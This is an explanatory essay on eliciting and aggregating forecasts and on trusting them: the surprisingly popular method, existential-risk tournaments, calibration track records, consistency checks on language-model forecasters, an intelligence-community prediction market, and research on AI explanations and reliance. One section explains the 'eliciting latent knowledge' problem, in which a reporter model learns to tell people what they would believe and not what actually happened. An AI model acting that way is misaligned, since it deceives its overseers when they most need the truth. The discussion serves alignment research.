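Other methods ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia isn't the capital and 90% if it is. People who know these figures but aren't sure of the answer will predict a share in between, say 75%. Only 60% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted. The surprisingly popular method therefore chooses "no", which is correct, even though the majority said yes.

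The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, uses the same comparison to pay individuals. The main part of the score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. If everyone predicted 75% yes, the scores are

yes: log(0.60 / 0.75) ≈ −0.22

no: log(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ +0.47

A second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares. People who believe "yes" tend to treat their own opinion as a sign that "yes" is common, so they expect it to be more common than others predict. Answering honestly is then their best strategy if the crowd is large, everyone else is honest, and people start from the same assumptions and update on their evidence correctly. The surprisingly popular method relies on similar assumptions about how people reason, but it doesn't need the payments if people are willing to answer honestly.

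On 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The method helps because a majority vote counts shared knowledge once for every voter. With art prices, for example, everyone knows that expensive paintings are rare. A typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of professionals got it right only 10% of the time.

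Predictions about other people's answers therefore contain information about shared evidence that a crowd probability alone lacks. Developers would have to collect these predictions themselves, because forecasting sites generally record only people's own forecasts. The method also selects an answer, not a probability. If people disagree about whether a risk is 0.4% or 3%, the answer to "will it happen?" is "no" either way. An organiser could ask whether the risk is above 1%, but that would give only a rough label. As Prelec and colleagues point out, the method can't make up for evidence that the respondents don't have.

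### Two groups and two answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a hard case for any of these methods. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity over the next century. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%.

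The organisers rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy, and the participants exchanged millions of words. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, ask why rational people with an incentive to persuade each other didn't converge.

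A model trained on the superforecasters' numbers would learn to answer about 0.4%, and one trained on the experts' numbers about 3%. Combining the groups still requires choosing a method, since averaging the two figures gives 1.7% and averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%. If individual forecasts were pooled, the result would also depend on how many people of each kind the organisers had recruited.

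The outcome will come too late to be useful, and even in 2100 it would hardly settle which forecast was better. Human survival would favour a 0.4% forecast of extinction over a 3% one by a factor of only 0.996 / 0.97, or about 1.03. Questions that resolve sooner are the natural substitute. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the groups on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. Even a clear lead for one group would have helped only if skill at forecasting the next three years carries over to the next eighty.

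*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for this kind of question, but the method can't show which group is right either. If the organisers score people against their own group, superforecasters do best by answering near 0.4% and experts by answering near 3%. Scoring them against the other group rewards each side for entering a number it doesn't believe.

Reasons might help, although the tournament is evidence that they may not help much. They are most useful when they lead to a nearer event on which the two sides disagree, because that event will resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it in 2023 to look for the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

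A developer could also avoid choosing between the groups by training one model on both sets of numbers, with the group's name as an input. The model would then predict how superforecasters and experts would each answer a question about extinction. Neither prediction would be the model's own best estimate of the risk.

### Reporting the truth or predicting people's answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu examine this difference in a more general setting in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, while the picture still looked fine. To predict the picture correctly, the AI must in some sense represent what really happened. The researchers want to train a second part, the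 reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply training answers only for scenes they understand, and they hope the reporter will stay honest on harder ones. Two different reporters would fit those answers. The "direct translator" turns what the AI has worked out into an answer, while the "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from looking at the video. Wherever people are right, both give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ when the camera would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If the training answers contain any mistakes, the loss favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

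Crowd probabilities contain many errors, such as political prices that are too close to 50%, so training only on prices favours a model that predicts the crowd over one that predicts the events themselves. Restricting the training data to subjects where the crowd is well calibrated would remove that advantage, but both kinds of model would then fit the labels equally well, so the labels would not determine which one the developer got.

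Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they count a strategy as a failure if they can describe one plausible situation where it goes wrong. Their argument shows that a model might learn to predict people's answers, not that it usually would. The argument also matters only if the model knows something the crowd doesn't. When asked about extinction from AI, a model may have no better estimate than the crowd's.

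One partial remedy is to train a model to answer two separate requests. It would train on all questions to predict the crowd's forecast, and only on resolved questions to give its own probability, because there its answers can be scored against actual outcomes. On a question that never resolves, the developer would ask for the model's own probability. This still depends on the model's skill at giving its own probability carrying over to questions that differ from every resolved one.

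### Hiding known outcomes

A developer can test that by pretending that some resolved questions never resolved. The first step is to pick a whole topic, or all questions that look more than a year ahead, and hide the outcomes. Hiding a random selection would be too easy, since close relatives of the hidden questions would remain in the training data. The developer then trains the same model in four ways and scores each version on a separate set of questions of the hidden kind:

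| Version | Labels for other questions | Labels for questions of the hidden kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Outcomes | None |
| B | Outcomes | Crowd probabilities |
| C | Crowd probabilities | Crowd probabilities |
| D | Outcomes | Outcomes |

If B beats A, crowd probabilities help where outcomes are missing. If B also beats C, outcomes on other subjects helped correct the crowd's bias. D shows how much the missing outcomes reduce performance. The crowd probabilities must date from the day of the forecast, and the questions must have resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff.

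The same test can show whether a model reports its best estimate or predicts the crowd. It is most informative on questions where the crowd was consistently wrong. If the crowd said 70% and the events happened 83% of the time, a model that predicts the crowd will answer about 70%. With Brier scores, it would take about 130 independent questions for the average advantage of answering 83% instead of 70% to reach twice its standard error.

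Burns and colleagues ran similar experiments with labels from a small model instead of the crowd, but none involved forecasting. No published study seems to have run the full comparison on forecasting questions.

Even a good result would need some caution, because people who forecast the hidden questions expected to be scored against the outcome, while people who estimate the effect of a rejected policy don't. A developer could reduce this difference by collecting new forecasts under reciprocal scoring on questions that will resolve. Long horizons are harder to imitate, since questions that resolve within two or three years can't show how well a model would forecast events in 2100.

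## Trusting a forecast that comes without reasons

Most people who use a forecast see only a number, such as a 5% chance that a bank will fail this year, and have to decide how much to rely on it. They can't test the model by retraining it with some outcomes hidden. The number deserves trust if forecasts like it are accurate, but people may trust or distrust it for other reasons. US intelligence agencies made little use of a prediction market that appears to have been at least as accurate as their written reports. In one experiment, people became more confident after reading explanations that made their answers no more accurate.

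### What a track record can show

Past forecasts can show that a forecaster is reliable even if nobody knows how it works, but it may take a lot of them. Suppose a model has given many events a 5% chance, and an insurer wants to know whether such events really happen 10% of the time, which would double its payouts. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the actual frequency. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detecting the error requires this many resolved questions:

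n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Checking whether events forecast at 5% actually happen 10% of the time takes about 185 forecasts, since (0.427 + 0.252) / 0.05 is about 13.6, which gives 185 when squared. If the model is right, about 9 of the 185 events will happen, and more than 15 would be surprising. If the actual frequency is 10%, the count will be above 15 about four times in five.

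| Stated probability | Actual frequency | Resolved questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 83% | 88 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 |

The first row is the error Le estimated for political prices, which would show up fairly quickly on a busy exchange. To detect that a small risk is really twice the stated probability, the record has to be long enough that we would expect nine or ten events if the stated probability were right. The questions must also be independent, so 185 questions about one election would not be enough.

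Few forecasters have records that long. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the company's own report, covers 1,141 markets that resolved over 12 years and gives an average calibration error of less than one percentage point. That is about 95 markets a year. If a tenth of them stood near 5%, it would take 19 years to collect 185 such forecasts. A user could reach that number sooner by pooling forecasts of coups, bank failures and epidemics, but would have to assume that a forecaster who is reliable about one is reliable about the others. No forecaster has a record on a new kind of event. A developer may also replace an AI model long before enough of its forecasts have resolved.

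A good record can also be luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' concern that, with new AI systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human benchmark by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would. The superforecasters also pointed out that many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sports and financial data. Success on those questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast a coup.

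### Checks that need no reasons

Some checks can be run on the day of the forecast. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models sets of related questions whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. A model that gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election must be wrong about at least one of them. If it traded at those prices, someone could sell it a contract on each party that pays $1 if that party wins, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

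Their main measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee in this way against an automated market maker. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite q, the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The measure is zero when the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%, and Paleka and colleagues chose that value as the threshold for failing the check. It rises to 0.057 for 89% and 1%, although their total is also ten points off, because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites.

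How well consistency predicts accuracy depends on the check. The best predictor was the multiplication rule, which says that the chance of a ceasefire, times the chance that it would last a year if it happened, must equal the chance of both. Across the models tested, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from the news. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, which explains part of the relationship, but error rates on a university-level knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores.

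A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate, since one that always answers 50% passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the targeted checks but were not reliably more accurate. According to *OpenForecaster*, training on outcomes reduced violations by 75% for the rule about two events both happening, but made forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent.

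Forecasts with a shared bias can pass these consistency tests perfectly. If a crowd turns every 83% into 70% and every 17% into 30%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 100%. A race with six candidates might expose that bias. Suppose the favourite's true chance is 83% and the other five have 3.4% each. Compressing their log-odds by the same factor gives the favourite 70% and the others about 14% each, a total of about 140%. But if the crowd overrates the favourite and underrates the rest so that the total stays at 100%, no consistency test will detect the bias.

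Disagreement among forecasters, or among repeated answers from one model, is another warning sign. Dai and colleagues found larger errors where their calibrator's curves were wider, although part of that relationship was automatic. Close agreement is a weaker sign of accuracy, because forecasters who have all read the same mistaken article will also agree. But a wide spread may come from a few well-informed people disagreeing with everyone else, in which case the average could be poor even though some individual forecasts are excellent.

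A user can also compare the forecast with one from an independent source. If two forecasters with the same information give 30% and 50%, at least one of them is off by ten points or more. Agreement is less informative, since both may have made the same mistake. A model trained on Metaculus forecasts is an especially poor check on Metaculus, because it will have learned many of the same errors.

### A prediction market inside US intelligence

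In 2010, US intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network, using points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 written reports by leading analysts. The reports contained analysis of what was driving events, along with forecasts in words, such as "moderate confidence" that violence would spread. The researchers turned these forecasts into 99 questions and posted them on the market.

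Five experienced analysts each read some of the reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports' forecasts implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the outcome, and the reports' were 42 points away. The market's newer information doesn't seem to explain its lead, which was smallest on the questions posted longest after a report came out. But of the 15 events the market put between 60% and 80%, only four happened.

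The readers also gave their own forecasts before and after reading. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, used these to challenge the result. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| What the readers thought the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Before they saw the reports, readers working alone were about as accurate as the market. Afterwards they were more accurate than the market, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports, and argued that the study had largely measured the readers' opinions.

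Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that any two forecasts of the same events will be correlated. A reader's own forecasts had an average correlation of 0.26 with the probabilities a different reader attributed to the reports, compared with 0.43 with the probabilities the same reader attributed to them. They estimated that the readers' bias accounted for roughly 12% of the variance. They also argued that the study measured the reports as readers understood them, which is what matters to a reader. That is fair, but it means the market's lead may partly reflect vague wording in the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 points or more.

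A report's reasons can apparently be useful to readers who reject its forecast. Readers who changed their minds after seeing a report's forecast became more accurate in only 72 of 153 cases when they moved toward it, but in 32 of 37 when they moved away. Those who moved away must have used something other than the forecast, and Stastny and Lehner credit the report's analysis of causes. Recent events probably helped too, since only nine changes went against the report's forecast once readers had updated it for current news.

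### Why officials made little use of it

The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. Its funding ran out in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about the market and the related forecasting tournament, and sorted the obstacles they raised:

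| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
| --- | --- |
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports, and analysts had little to gain from citing them. Some may have feared a record of their mistakes, or a system that gave junior staff the same say as senior staff. One interviewee hadn't known the market had any value and thought its users were bored people without "an actual job".

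The 8% for transparency suggests that missing reasons were not the main obstacle, but it may understate how much they mattered. The figures come from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, not one about reasons. One person counted under lack of interest said that officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted to know about the method, and others asked who the forecasters were. One wanted the forecasters' past accuracy, another wanted the evidence behind the forecast, and only a few asked for anything like reasons.

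Better explanations alone would therefore probably not have saved the market. Many interviewees thought it needed a powerful sponsor, and 60% favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. In December 2024, FAS's policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* was still arguing for crowd forecasting in US intelligence.

### How people weigh advice

Psychologists measure trust in numerical advice by how far people move toward it:

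weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, hears another person's guess of 1830 and settles on 1885. They have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the other guess, giving it a weight of about 0.27. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports the same average weight for 30 students who were given other students' guesses about historical dates without any reasons. A weight of 0.50 would have treated both guesses equally. The students had no grounds for thinking they were better informed than a random classmate, and they earned a bonus for accuracy.

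Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had found the same discounting and proposed that it happens because people know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported. If this is right, advice with reasons should carry more weight, although Yaniv's experiment with dates didn't test that. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Even a good record may not be enough to overcome the discounting. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, cite two experiments in which students kept ignoring a computer's good advice even when they could see that it was outperforming them.

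They also cite a forecasting study by Lawrence and others in which adding an explanation made people more willing to accept a computer's forecast. In their own experiment, they tested what kind of explanation works best by giving 116 business students 30 share-price charts, each with a forecast and a short or long explanation in confident or hesitant language. The students changed 41% to 45% of the single-number forecasts whichever version they saw. Length and confidence had small effects on how students adjusted the ranges around the forecasts, which they adjusted least when the explanation was both long and confident.

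How useful the students found an explanation mattered much more. The 47 students who rated the explanations changed 27% of the forecasts whose explanations they found helpful and 55% of those whose explanations they found misleading. Part of this gap may exist because students who already agreed with a forecast rated its explanation more highly.

Students found the explanations somewhat helpful on average, even though the explanations couldn't have been true. The researchers had generated the share prices artificially and made the forecasts with a standard statistical formula, so a government subsidy mentioned in one explanation had nothing to do with either. Students' final forecasts were also more accurate when they found the explanation helpful, probably because they left a sound forecast alone. A persuasive but false reason can therefore improve decisions if the forecast is good, and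 would presumably worsen them if the forecast were bad.

### Explanations from AI systems

People seem to give AI forecasts more weight than Yaniv's students gave each other's guesses. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave nearly the same weight to a personal AI (0.41) as to a human expert (0.44). The tasks in this experiment and Yaniv's were too different for a close comparison.

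Explanations help only if they lead people to accept good advice more often than bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of the participants. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The shares of wrong answers accepted follow from the paper's other figures:

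| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results support this less clearly than the paper suggests. Showing the model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, and it led to as many correct judgments as showing arguments on both sides. With 25 people per group and about 100 wrong answers, the differences in accepting wrong answers could all be due to chance. Still, only arguments on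 both sides substantially lowered acceptance of wrong answers, which makes them promising for forecasts where a mistaken "yes" would be harmful.

The type of task also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that an AI's explanations made people more confident on visual puzzles but not more accurate. The 27 participants solved the puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

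By contrast, explanations helped a separate group of 80 people answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the share of people who found the correct answer from 27.5% to 47.5%. This is probably because readers can check a logical argument against the question more easily than they can check a verbal description of a visual pattern.

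Forecasts fall between these tasks. A reader can check whether a one-day truce would count as a ceasefire, or whether a quoted report exists, but not whether a negotiator is bluffing. Explanations of forecasts should help most when they contain facts and rules that the reader can look up. People who distrust an AI may be more likely to look them up. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less used the underlying evidence more.

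### What users gain from reasons

The strongest argument for requiring reasons is that they show what would change the forecast. If a 30% chance of a ceasefire depends mainly on talks planned for next week, a reader knows to lower it when the talks are cancelled. Without that reason, the reader has to wait for a new number. Reasons also let people find a mistake, such as a misread deadline, before the outcome is known. Someone can also manipulate a market price without giving an argument that others could examine.

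Reasons matter even more to users who have information of their own. Suppose a crowd forecasts a 30% chance of a ceasefire, and an official has a secret report that would be three times as likely to exist if there were going to be no ceasefire than if there were going to be one. If the crowd knows nothing of what the report describes, the odds of a ceasefire fall from 3:7 to 1:7, and the official should believe 12.5%. If the crowd has already learned the same thing from another source, the official should still believe 30%. Without the crowd's reasons, the official can't tell which probability is right.

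Requiring reasons may lead people to judge a forecast by its explanation instead of its accuracy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations increased reliance on AI without improving joint decisions, and citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. The stated reasons may also not be the ones that produced the forecast. Rejecting every forecast that lacks reasons would discard useful ones, because a market price can combine the knowledge of hundreds of people even when none of them can explain the price.

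These objections are a good reason not to treat an explanation as proof that a forecast is accurate, but a weaker reason to withhold the explanation, especially from readers who can check it. A developer can reduce the risk by showing the track record first, then the evidence, then the best argument on each side.

### When a number is enough

A bare probability is enough when any plausible error would leave the decision the same. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. A forecast of 30% is enough to justify the precaution, even if the true figure is only 15%. A forecast of 4% is not enough to rule it out, because a true figure of 8% would reverse the decision, and detecting an error of that size would take a couple of hundred resolved questions.

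Forecasts without reasons also work well for decisions that people make many times, such as pricing routine insurance, because mistakes show up in the results and no single one is disastrous. They are useful for directing attention too. If a prediction market's probability of a ceasefire suddenly falls, an analyst has good reason to look for news, even if no one explains the fall.

Forecasts without reasons are much less suitable for rare, high-stakes decisions, where there are few past forecasts to check and a small error in the probability can change the decision. They are also inadequate when the user wants to influence the event, since a 30% chance of a ceasefire doesn't show which concession would make one more likely. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to forecast what will happen and written analysis to understand why. A bank regulator could use an unexplained 4% forecast to help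 decide which banks to inspect first, but would need to know the reasons for it before deciding that a large bank could do without a rescue plan.
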